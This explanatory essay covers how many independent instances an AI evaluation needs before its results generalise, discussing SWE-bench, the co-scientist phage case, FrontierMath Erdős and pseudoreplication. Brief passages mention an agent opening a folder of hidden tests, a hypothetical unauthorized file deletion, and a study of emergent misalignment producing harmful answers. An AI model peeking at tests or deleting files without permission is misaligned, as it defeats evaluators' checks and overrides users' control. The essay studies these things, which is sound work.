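# How many independent instances an AI evaluation needs before its result can be generalised

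## Instances, runs and claims that go beyond them

In an AI evaluation, an AI system attempts one or more tasks and a person or program scores its output. Companies use evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to release, and their customers use them to choose between products. Every evaluation covers a limited number of cases, but the decision based on it usually concerns other cases, such as tasks nobody tried or models nobody has trained yet. Statistical methods can help evaluators judge how far a result generalises, but only after they have decided what counts as a separate case and which other cases the conclusion is about.

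A coding agent is a language model inside a program (a harness, or scaffold) that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. An evaluator gives such an agent a user's bug report and a copy of the code repository for Django, a Python framework for building websites. If the agent fixes the bug, what can the evaluator conclude about other bugs in Django, other repositories, or agents built on other models?

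SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) containing 500 tasks of this kind. The agent receives the text of the bug report and the repository as it stood before a human fixed the bug (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). It does not see the human fix or the tests that came with it. A program then applies the agent's change and runs both the tests that failed because of the bug and those that already passed. The agent succeeds if all of these tests pass.

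Five terms cover what happens here:

- An *instance* is one separate case on which the result could have come out differently. In this example it is the bug.
- A *run* is one execution of the evaluation on an instance, here one attempt at the bug from a fresh copy of the repository. A second attempt at the same bug is another run. It is not another instance.
- A *match* is a result on an instance that agrees with a prediction, a reference answer or an earlier finding. Here a match means that the tests pass.
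- The *population of instances* is everything the claim is about, tested or not. It might be every bug reported against Django, or every bug in any Python project.
- A *scale claim* says that a result holds beyond the instances tested, either across a wider population or at larger sizes, such as bigger models.

What counts as an instance depends on the claim. If the claim is that a training method produces models that are good at fixing bugs, each model trained with that method is one instance. Testing one of those models on 500 bugs gives 500 measurements of a single instance.

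A match is also only as reliable as the check that produces it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the benchmark because test material had increasingly leaked into training data, and it recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject correct repairs, and others test so little that an incomplete repair passes.

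### How results nest

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the usual layers in evaluation results: responses belong to items, items to tasks, and tasks to broader domains, and the whole structure repeats for each model. For the coding agent, runs are grouped by bug and bugs by repository. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs from only twelve repositories, and Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the bugs come from Django and over 80 percent from the five largest repositories. An evaluator therefore has 500 instances for a claim about bugs in these projects, but at most twelve, very unevenly covered, for a claim about Python repositories in general.

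Trained models nest in a similar way. Developers save a model's state at intervals during training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Checkpoints belong to a training run (a different thing from a run of an evaluation), and training runs belong to a model family. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an open family of language models, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each training run accounts for 154 of these checkpoints, so the number of independent instances is much smaller than 7,000. With the five original runs, there are ten runs at each of five sizes, and those ten differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. This gives ten instances for studying how a Pythia model of a given size tends to turn out, but only one for studying model families.

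### A hundred runs and one instance

A set of results can therefore be large and still contain a single instance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, collected 584 runs of coding agents on one task. The agent had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and the score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. Six pairings of an agent with a model were each run 52 times. Scores from identical runs of one pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095 from lowest to highest, so comparing pairings by a single run of each would depend largely on chance.

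All of that applies to one task. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the main scores came from other 2006 flights. On those flights, none of the 446 rule-abiding programs did worse than the code the agents started from. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from 2007, 33 did worse than the starting code, and the average gain fell to a third of what it had been. More runs scored on 2006 flights would not have revealed this.

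A score over 500 bugs still comes from a single run if the agent attempted each bug once, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each over all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing had changed between the runs. Many published improvements are of that size, so readers need to know both the number of instances and the number of runs per instance.

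Three statistical terms make the difference between the two counts exact. The *probability* of success on a bug is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent tried it endlessly; seven successes in ten runs give an estimate of 0.7. *Variance* measures how spread out results are, and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is in the same units as the results.

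Two kinds of variance matter here. *Between-instance variance*, B, is how much the true success probability differs from one bug to another. *Within-instance variance*, W, is how much results differ between runs on the same bug. If an evaluator draws n bugs at random from a population and runs the agent K times on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

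The formula follows from Miller's (2024) analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Extra instances shrink both terms, whereas extra runs shrink only the W term.

Miller works through a case in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. With those values, one run on each of 100 bugs gives an average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A hundred runs on one bug give a standard deviation of 29 points, and 98 percent of the variance comes from the choice of bug. In practice B is unknown, and an evaluator with only one bug can't estimate it, because that takes at least two instances.

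### One score, two error bars

Evaluators usually report uncertainty as a *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate. If they repeated the evaluation many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. For a large evaluation, the 95 percent interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the average across such repeats.

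But "repeated the whole evaluation" is ambiguous, because the evaluator could use the same questions or fresh questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give the two readings separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in it.

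Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate, but their error bars will differ except by coincidence. When the questions are fixed, only the runs add random variation, so B drops out of the formula and the variance is W/(nK), whereas B stays in for generalized accuracy. With Miller's values, 500 questions and ten runs on each give an interval of about plus or minus 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 points for generalized accuracy. With more and more runs, the first margin would shrink towards zero and the second towards about 2.5 points.

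Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, says that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. There can therefore be strong evidence that one model beats another on these questions while it remains uncertain which is better at similar questions. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of n gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's preferred method, a mixed model, can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy further, but it requires more assumptions.

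In the same summary, the tested models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Their results on the table problems varied less from run to run than on the logic problems, but more from question to question. New questions are therefore relatively more useful for generalising about the table problems, and repeated runs for the logic problems.

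Economists encountered this ambiguity earlier. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) gives an example of data in 100 groups with two correct standard errors, one much larger than the other. The smaller is correct if the 100 groups make up the whole population, and the larger if the population includes groups that weren't sampled. Researchers can't tell from the data which one to use. For SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding choice is whether to make a claim about only its twelve repositories or about others as well.

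### Five claims in order of reach

From one repaired bug to a general statement about AI there are several steps, and each needs evidence of its own kind. In order of reach, an evaluator might claim that:

1. the agent repaired this bug once;
2. the agent repairs this bug reliably;
3. the agent repairs a certain share of the tested bugs on average;
4. the agent repairs about that share across a population of bugs;
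5. the result continues at larger sizes, for instance when a bigger model drives the agent.

One run is enough to show that something happened once, provided the match is genuine. This is sometimes all a safety evaluator needs, because one real success shows that a model can do a dangerous thing.

Measuring an agent's reliability requires repeated runs on the same instance. Bjarnason and colleagues use two measures to separate what an agent can do from what it does dependably: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for coding, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. Repeated runs are needed even when the model's "temperature" is set to 0, which turns off the deliberate randomness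 in its output, because the runs still differed.

Benchmark accuracy is the average result over the tested instances. Measuring it requires a result for every instance, including failures, and enough runs to make the average stable. It does not measure reliability on any one bug, because an agent that always fixes half the bugs and never fixes the other half has the same average as one that fixes each bug half the time.

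To make a claim about a population, the evaluator needs many instances and a reason to think that they represent it. The formulas assume a random draw, but SWE-bench Verified is not a random sample. Its makers kept only fixes that came with tests, and human reviewers then removed over two-thirds of the tasks they started from. Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could finish around 90 percent of the remaining tasks within an hour. The most natural population for the benchmark is something like short, clearly described fixes in well-known Python projects. The wider error bar of generalized accuracy accounts for an unlucky draw from that population, but it does not support claims about a different one, such as fixes to private company code.

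A gain on SWE-bench may not carry over to other coding tasks, even in the same repository. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) took models that other groups had trained further on SWE-bench-style repairs and tested them on different tasks from Django itself: writing a function from its description, completing a half-written one, and finding and repairing a deliberately broken one. The extra training brought limited gains or none. The test ran without a harness, so it may have missed skills in using tools, but the result counts against reading a SWE-bench gain as a gain in coding generally.

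When a claim is about a training method, the population is the models trained with it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) observed in *The MultiBERTs* that most published findings about BERT, an early language model, came from a few released checkpoints. Those findings apply to the released models but may not hold for the training procedure in general, so the team trained 25 new copies from different seeds.

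A claim about larger sizes needs results at several sizes, preferably from several training runs at each, and some reason to expect the trend to continue. In the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy drop in the later part of training at the four smaller sizes, from 14 to 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but not at 410 million. Anyone who had stopped at 160 million would have had four sizes in agreement, with ten training runs at each, and would have predicted the next size wrongly. The only two training runs with clearly abnormal accuracy were at 410 million, so an evaluator with one run at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of drawing an outlier.

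## What one match shows and what it does not

A system solves one hard problem, and readers conclude that it can solve hard problems of that kind. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The match was not luck. A system without the ability in question would rarely have produced it.
2. Nobody had leaked or hinted the answer. The system worked it out instead of finding it in its training data or its instructions.
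3. The instance was typical. It had no peculiar feature that made success easier there than elsewhere in the population.
4. The evaluator would have reported a failure too.

The reader infers from these four premises that the system succeeds on most instances in the population. Any of them can be false. Even if all are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system with a mediocre success rate will also succeed on a typical instance fairly often.

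### One success in one trial

Suppose all four premises hold and the evaluator drew the instance at random. The unknown is p, the probability that the system succeeds on a randomly drawn instance. A 95 percent lower bound on p is the smallest value that gives the observed result at least a 5 percent chance. With a single trial, the chance of a success is p, so the bound is 5 percent. By the usual standard, then, one success in one trial is compatible with a system that fails on 19 out of 20 instances.

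A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated degree of belief and updates it on the evidence, gives a little more. Say that before the trial the evaluator considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable (a uniform prior). The chance that the rate exceeds 90 percent is then 10 percent. A success makes each rate more or less probable in proportion to p, so the chance becomes

$$\int_{0.9}^{1} 2p\,dp = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

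The match has nearly doubled the chance that the system is highly reliable, but only to 19 percent. There is still a 25 percent chance that the system fails more often than it succeeds. These figures assume a uniform prior, which is a convention. An evaluator with good reasons to expect a high success rate would end up more confident, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the match.

Comparing two definite hypotheses is often more useful. If one person thinks a method works on 95 percent of instances and another thinks it works on 30 percent, a single match favours the first hypothesis by 0.95 to 0.30, or about 3.2 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of 76 percent. Each further match on an independent instance multiplies the ratio by the same factor, so five matches in total favour the higher rate by about 318 to 1.

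In this comparison, a failure shifts the odds more than a match does. One failure favours the 30 percent hypothesis by 0.70 to 0.05, or 14 to 1, so after four matches and one failure the higher rate is ahead by only about 7 to 1. An evaluator who stops after the first match therefore skips the observations most likely to change the answer.

Multiplying the ratios requires new instances. If an agent always succeeds or always fails on a given bug, five runs on that bug give the same 3.2 to 1 ratio as one run.

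### A match with an unpublished discovery

Google's AI co-scientist is a set of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. Testing a new hypothesis can take years of laboratory work. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait by giving the system a question that their own laboratories had already answered but not published.

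The question concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), build their own capsids but no tails, yet they turn up in many species of bacteria. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, spent years with their teams working out how. They found that the capsids leave the cell without tails and attach to loose tails from various phages outside it. The tail a capsid picks up determines which bacteria its DNA can enter.

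The researchers gave the co-scientist their question, an introduction and a list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Within two days it returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages.

The chance of getting this match by luck depends on how many plausible answers there were, which nobody knows. If there were ten and the system had ordered them at random, the right one would have come first 10 percent of the time and in the top five 50 percent of the time. The first-place ranking is therefore much stronger evidence against luck than a place in the top five would have been.

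A direct leak also seems unlikely. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview with both researchers, Costa says they kept the work secret until they had filed a patent. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* describes the hypothesis as unique to the team.

Hints were available, though, because large parts of the answer had been in print since January 2023. That month, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which Penadés co-wrote, reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only phage tails to form infective particles. A commentary in the same issue, *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), also described these elements stealing tails from "helper" phages, which the elements depend on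 to spread. *Google's latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers* (Griffin, 2025) reports that the co-scientist received the paper by Alqurainy and colleagues as part of its input.

| Part of the explanation | In print before the test? | In the co-scientist's first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make capsids and take tails from phages | Yes, since 2023 | Yes |
| The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter | Yes, for decades | Yes |
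| Capsids and tails from separate sources can join outside a cell | Yes, for ordinary phages | No |
| cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages | No | Yes, ranked first |
| cf-PICI capsids leave the cell without tails and find them outside | No | No |

The co-scientist contributed the step from "tails" to "different tails", a short step that the specialists had missed for years. Penadés says in the interview that they were biased because they assumed that anything released from an infected cell already has its tail. The co-scientist either did not make that assumption or overlooked it. The researchers also gave other AI systems the same input, and none found the answer, which is good evidence that the hints alone did not make the question easy.

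The match was looser than some accounts imply. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the hypothesis "precisely matched" the team's main discovery. Penadés more modestly describes the final picture as right but says many of the new concepts in the team's own paper were missing. The system did point to two proteins, the adapter and the connector, that the team had found to control which tails fit. But in a second round, when the researchers pressed it on how the capsids and tails could ever meet, its reply was, in Penadés's word, "crap". They did not mention that round in their preprint.

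The choice of question matters too. Costa had first asked the co-scientist about conjugation, a different way bacteria exchange DNA. It returned five hypotheses, and checking even the best of them would have taken months. Penadés proposed the cf-PICI question because the team already knew the answer. He says he probably wouldn't have been interested if Costa had found the conjugation hypotheses unimpressive. He calls cf-PICIs "the perfect system to test", since everything needed for the answer was already in the literature. Many research questions instead require a measurement that nobody has made.

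The match supports the claim that, given a suitable question and the relevant papers, the co-scientist can combine published findings into a correct hypothesis that experts had overlooked. The system's other laboratory tests are better evidence of how often it does this. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tested existing drugs that the system had suggested for a form of leukaemia, and three of the first five reduced the survival of cancer cells. In a second set, restricted to drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, one of three had a clear effect. For liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at two of three proposed targets worked in miniature lab-grown livers.

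That makes six successes in eleven. Pooling them is crude, because "success" meant something different each time, but the total favours a 30 percent success rate over a 95 percent one by about 530 to 1. Adding the phage match only lowers this to about 170 to 1. A rate near 55 percent fits better than either, and could still be very useful to a laboratory. Experts also chose which suggestions to test (from a list of thirty in the first leukaemia set), so the fractions measure the combined performance of the system and the experts. Hints are a concern here too. Griffin quotes Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, as saying that the fibrosis drugs were already well established as fibrosis treatments.

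Gottweis and colleagues also followed the co-scientist's output on 203 research goals, but they measured it with a rating from the system's own tournament. Later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones, which does not establish whether any of them are true. The researchers describe their laboratory validation as preliminary.

More instances may be slow to arrive. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" and that other scientists could not easily replicate it without working with Google. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) opens with the phage story and argues that AI has made hypotheses easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. If so, a few confirmed cases will attract a lot of attention, and most of the hypotheses generated alongside them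 will remain untested.

### Attempts that nobody reports

Selective reporting can turn luck into apparent evidence. Suppose that 20 teams each test a system on a different problem, that the system has no real ability, and that each test has a 5 percent chance of a spurious match. The chance of at least one match is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

If only successful teams publish, readers will probably see a match, and the published account may be accurate in every detail.

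The same reasoning shows how much selective reporting weakens the evidence. If the evaluator announces a single attempt beforehand and it produces a match, the match favours a 95 percent success rate over a 5 percent rate of flukes by 19 to 1. If the evaluator instead makes 20 attempts and would announce any match, a system with a 95 percent success rate is practically certain to produce an announcement, but a useless system with a 5 percent fluke rate has a 64 percent chance of producing one too, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The announcement gives almost no evidence for a success rate of 95 percent over one of 30 percent, because either system would nearly always succeed at least once in 20 attempts.

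In mathematics, solutions can be checked much better, but missing attempts are still a problem. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions like these "a numerator without a denominator". A success rate also requires the number of problems attempted, since ten announced solutions could come from twelve problems or ten thousand.

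Adamczewski and Bloom take this complaint about reporting, and three others, from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. The others are that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost, that it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the systems, and that part of a solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

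### Sixty-eight targets fixed in advance

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark designed to give the number of problems attempted as well as the number solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. In August 2026 it listed 652 as open, and Bloom selected the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. The research group Epoch AI then ran every model on the whole selection. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

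The benchmark's 68 targets are conjectures covering 65 problems in Bloom's catalogue. One problem is to find the minimum number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Another problem has two conjectures. Epoch AI often calls all 68 "problems", which slightly overstates the number of separate cases.

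Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on September 1. Each model could try each of the 68 conjectures once, and an attempt ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 conjectures, or 3 percent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1.

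The fixed budget kept one of GPT-6 Astra's results out of the score. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at a cheaper model's rates, and the attempts ran with nearly twice the intended budget. During that run, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every subset must have a different sum. Erdős had posed it by 1931, which probably made it the oldest open Erdős problem. The disproof would have been the most striking result of the run, but it cost $405 at the true prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it.

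Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and reported them separately. Counting every attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures at least once. It solved one in six out of six attempts, another in four out of four, the 1931 conjecture in two out of four, and each of the remaining two in one out of three. It also completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. A press release about the five solutions could have been accurate without mentioning those failures. An evaluator who had tested only the conjecture solved in all six attempts would have had perfectly consistent results and a far too high estimate of the success rate.

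The apparent cost of a solution also depends on which attempts are counted. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, or about $44,000 per solution. The two cheapest successful attempts cost only $47 and $84.

A score of 3 percent may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. This is especially likely if the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. The AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive one deep result from scratch. Adamczewski and Bloom say the scores may be substantial underestimates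 for this reason. The score measures how often a model solves and formalises one of these conjectures within $300, and it remains unknown how often a model finds a correct argument.

The figure also comes from an unusually hard set of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent searched for proofs of 353 formalised statements about Erdős problems, which nobody had selected for interest or difficulty. It resolved nine, but these amounted to only four unambiguously settled problems. The second round of First Proof used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and on seven of them at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade. There is no single success rate for AI on research mathematics, and solving a problem from one of these collections is weak evidence of how AI would do on the others.

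By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the 17 came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This is fast progress, but the count includes solutions by anyone, with any number of attempts and at any cost, so it isn't a model's score. The published solutions may also enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended.

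### Where one instance is enough

One instance is enough to support some claims, the simplest being that something is possible. GPT-6 Astra's two scored solutions show that an AI system can solve serious open problems without human guidance, and its failures on the other 66 conjectures don't weaken that conclusion. The instance need not be typical, and it doesn't matter how many failures went unreported, provided that a match is very unlikely to be spurious, as is the case with Lean's checks. A looser check may not be enough, because if each attempt has a 5 percent chance of a spurious match, enough attempts will produce apparent proof that the system can do something it can't.

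One instance can also refute a claim that something always or never happens. Alpöge's counterexample disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, however many other cases fit the conjecture. If a developer says that an agent never deletes files without permission, a single confirmed unauthorized deletion disproves the claim. It does not show how common such deletions are. If the developer changes the claim to "almost never", it becomes a claim about a rate, which takes many instances to test.

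When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, it establishes that one formal statement follows from the stated axioms. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, people still have to judge whether the formal statement says what the original problem meant, whether the result is new and how much human help went into it. A proof of one theorem, however famous, also does not show how often an AI system would prove other theorems.

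The philosopher John Norton offers a defence of generalising from one case. According to his material theory of induction, background knowledge about the subject, rather than a universal rule, determines when a few instances support a general conclusion. Chemists know that pure samples of an element share a melting point, so if one sample of the element bismuth melts at 271 °C, they can conclude that other samples will too. One sample of wax supports no such conclusion, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. A statistician who knew nothing about chemistry would treat the two cases alike, because the number of samples is the same.

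AI evaluators sometimes have background knowledge of the first sort. If an evaluator knows that the harness puts the folder of hidden tests in the same place for every task, a single run in which an agent opens that folder shows that the tests are exposed on all of the tasks. It does not show that the agent will look at them each time. Exact copies of a model are like samples of bismuth in many respects. Separately trained models are more like wax, since some findings from one model have not held for a second model trained in the same way.

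On this view, the calculations at the start of the section apply to an evaluator who knows of no reason to expect the result on one instance to hold for others. Anyone who wants to conclude more from a single match should state such a reason. For the co-scientist, it might be that most open questions in biology have answers already scattered through published papers. Nobody has shown this, and Penadés considers his own question unusually suitable in that respect.

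## Choosing the unit and checking independence

A second match adds as much evidence as the first only if the two instances are independent, meaning they share no cause, apart from what the claim asserts, that would make them succeed or fail together. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as one instance and look for shared causes before tallying matches.

### From the claim to the unit

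Three steps lead from a claim to its unit:

1. Write the claim as a full sentence.
2. Name the population that the sentence covers, including members nobody has tested.
3. Work out what someone would have to do to draw a new member of that population. Whatever they would have to choose or create afresh is the unit.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for new engineering researchers, describes the third step as finding the level at which conditions are "independently re-rolled". In its example, a student simulates a computer network and records the delays of a million packets. If they all come from one simulation, with one network layout and one seed, the student has observed a single unit a million times, and an error bar based on a million observations will be far too narrow. The simplest remedy is to run the simulation with, say, 30 seeds,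 summarise each run as one number, such as its mean delay, and do the statistics on those 30 numbers.

The same steps work for AI evaluations. If the claim is that an agent can fix bugs in Python projects it has never seen, a new member of the population is a new project, so the unit is the project rather than the bug.

If the claim is that a training method makes models more honest, a new member is a model trained from a fresh seed. If the claim covers the method on any training data, a new member also needs new data.

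The unit is harder to choose for a claim about a behaviour across models, such as "language models flatter their users". Models with different names may not be independent instances, because two sizes from one family, or two fine-tuned versions of one base model, share most of their development history. The family is often the safer unit, but this leaves few instances, and they are not a random sample.

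Some claims cover two populations. "Models trained with this method solve more problems of this kind" is about both untested models and untested problems. An evaluator who tests two models on 500 problems has two instances of models and 500 of problems, and adding problems can't make up for having so few models. *Generalisability theory* splits the variance in results among several sources, such as models and problems, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate people's writing.

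In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) advises researchers to define the unit while designing the study. An evaluator who chooses the unit after seeing the results can pick whichever one makes them look significant.

### Pseudoreplication

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) uses the example of an ecologist who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at one depth of a lake than at another. The ecologist leaves eight mesh bags of leaves at a single spot one metre down and eight more at a single spot ten metres down, and a test on the 16 bags finds a significant difference. But the test compared only two spots, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The unit is the location, and the eight bags at each location are repeated measurements of that one unit.

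Hurlbert used the term *pseudoreplication* for the error of counting repeated observations of one unit as separate units. It affected 27 percent of the 176 field experiments in Hurlbert's survey, and 48 percent of those that used statistical tests.

An AI developer makes the same mistake by training one model with method A and one with method B, testing both on 500 tasks, and concluding that A is the better method. The tasks correspond to the bags. The test can show that one model beats the other on tasks of this kind, but two models trained with the same method might also have differed.

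*Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993) lists three common forms of the error. The developer's comparison is *simple* pseudoreplication because it has one unit per treatment. Treating the 154 checkpoints of one Pythia training run as 154 models would be *temporal* pseudoreplication. In *sacrificial* pseudoreplication, the researcher has real replicates but discards the information they provide, for instance by pooling 500 answers from each of ten trained models into 5,000 answers.

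In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark made a similar argument about words. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and read the nouns faster. Psychologists commonly treated the people as a sample but the words as a fixed set, so a significant result meant that people in general would read those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs. Researchers nevertheless presented such results as facts about all nouns and verbs, an error Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which false positives could, in extreme cases, be at least ten times as frequent as intended, or at least half the time for a test at the usual 5 percent level.

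Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that researchers treat participants as a sample because they want to draw conclusions about all language users, and that words need the same treatment because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about other words too. Choosing between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy means deciding whether to treat test questions as a sample in the same way.

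Clark's fallacy appears in a well-known AI result. GSM-Symbolic is a set of 5,000 school mathematics problems. Its makers turned 100 existing problems into templates and produced 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, which they took as a sign that language models do not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with an analysis that let difficulty vary between templates, and they resampled whole templates to measure the uncertainty. Only 8 of the 20 had a statistically significant change.

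The other 12 models showed no significant change, but they may still have been affected, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop. The fall in all 25 models does not amount to 25 separate confirmations, because every model faced the same variants. Długosz and colleagues found that these variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder and could have lowered every model's score.

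### One experiment, several counts

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower set of examples. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject may begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigated the effect in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

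One of Nadaf's test sets has 195 rows. Each row contains a question, a harmful answer and a harmless one, and the test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. Many questions recur with different pairs of answers, so the 195 rows form only 75 clusters, each consisting of one question and its variants. Nadaf averages the rows within each cluster and analyses the 75 averages. Another test produced 5,200 written answers to only eight questions.

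In one case the choice of unit moved a result across the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Nadaf blocked fine-tuning from changing certain directions in the model's weights, and the model's preference for harmful answers fell. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the intervention had no effect, was 0.033 with rows as the unit and 0.052 with clusters. The two p-values represent similar evidence, and the estimated effect was larger with clusters.

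Pseudoreplication can also make an effect look convincingly absent. In another experiment, Nadaf tested whether an edit reduced harmful behaviour more than it reduced the ability to write a harmful character. An analysis that treated each row as independent ruled out any difference larger than a limit Nadaf had set in advance, but an analysis by cluster did not.

The study's main result also has several counts. Nadaf removed a small set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, and the share of harmful answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. The 27.7 percent comes from 2,100 answers, but the number of instances depends on the claim:

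| What the claim covers | Instances behind the 27.7 percent |
|---|---|
| Other questions of this kind | 83 clusters of questions |
| Other fine-tuning runs of this model | 3 seeds |
| Other models | 1 model |

Each row of this table needs a different error bar. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by resampling the questions, but as Nadaf explains, this keeps the trained models fixed, so the interval reflects variation between sets of questions but not between training runs.

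### What correlated results are worth

Repeated runs on the same instance are worth something, though less than runs on new instances. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, determines how much less. It is the share of the variance that lies between instances:

$$\rho = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

Here B is the between-instance variance and W the within-instance variance, as before. Repeats add nothing when ρ is 1, because every run on an instance gives the same result, but they are as good as new instances when ρ is 0, because the instances do not differ.

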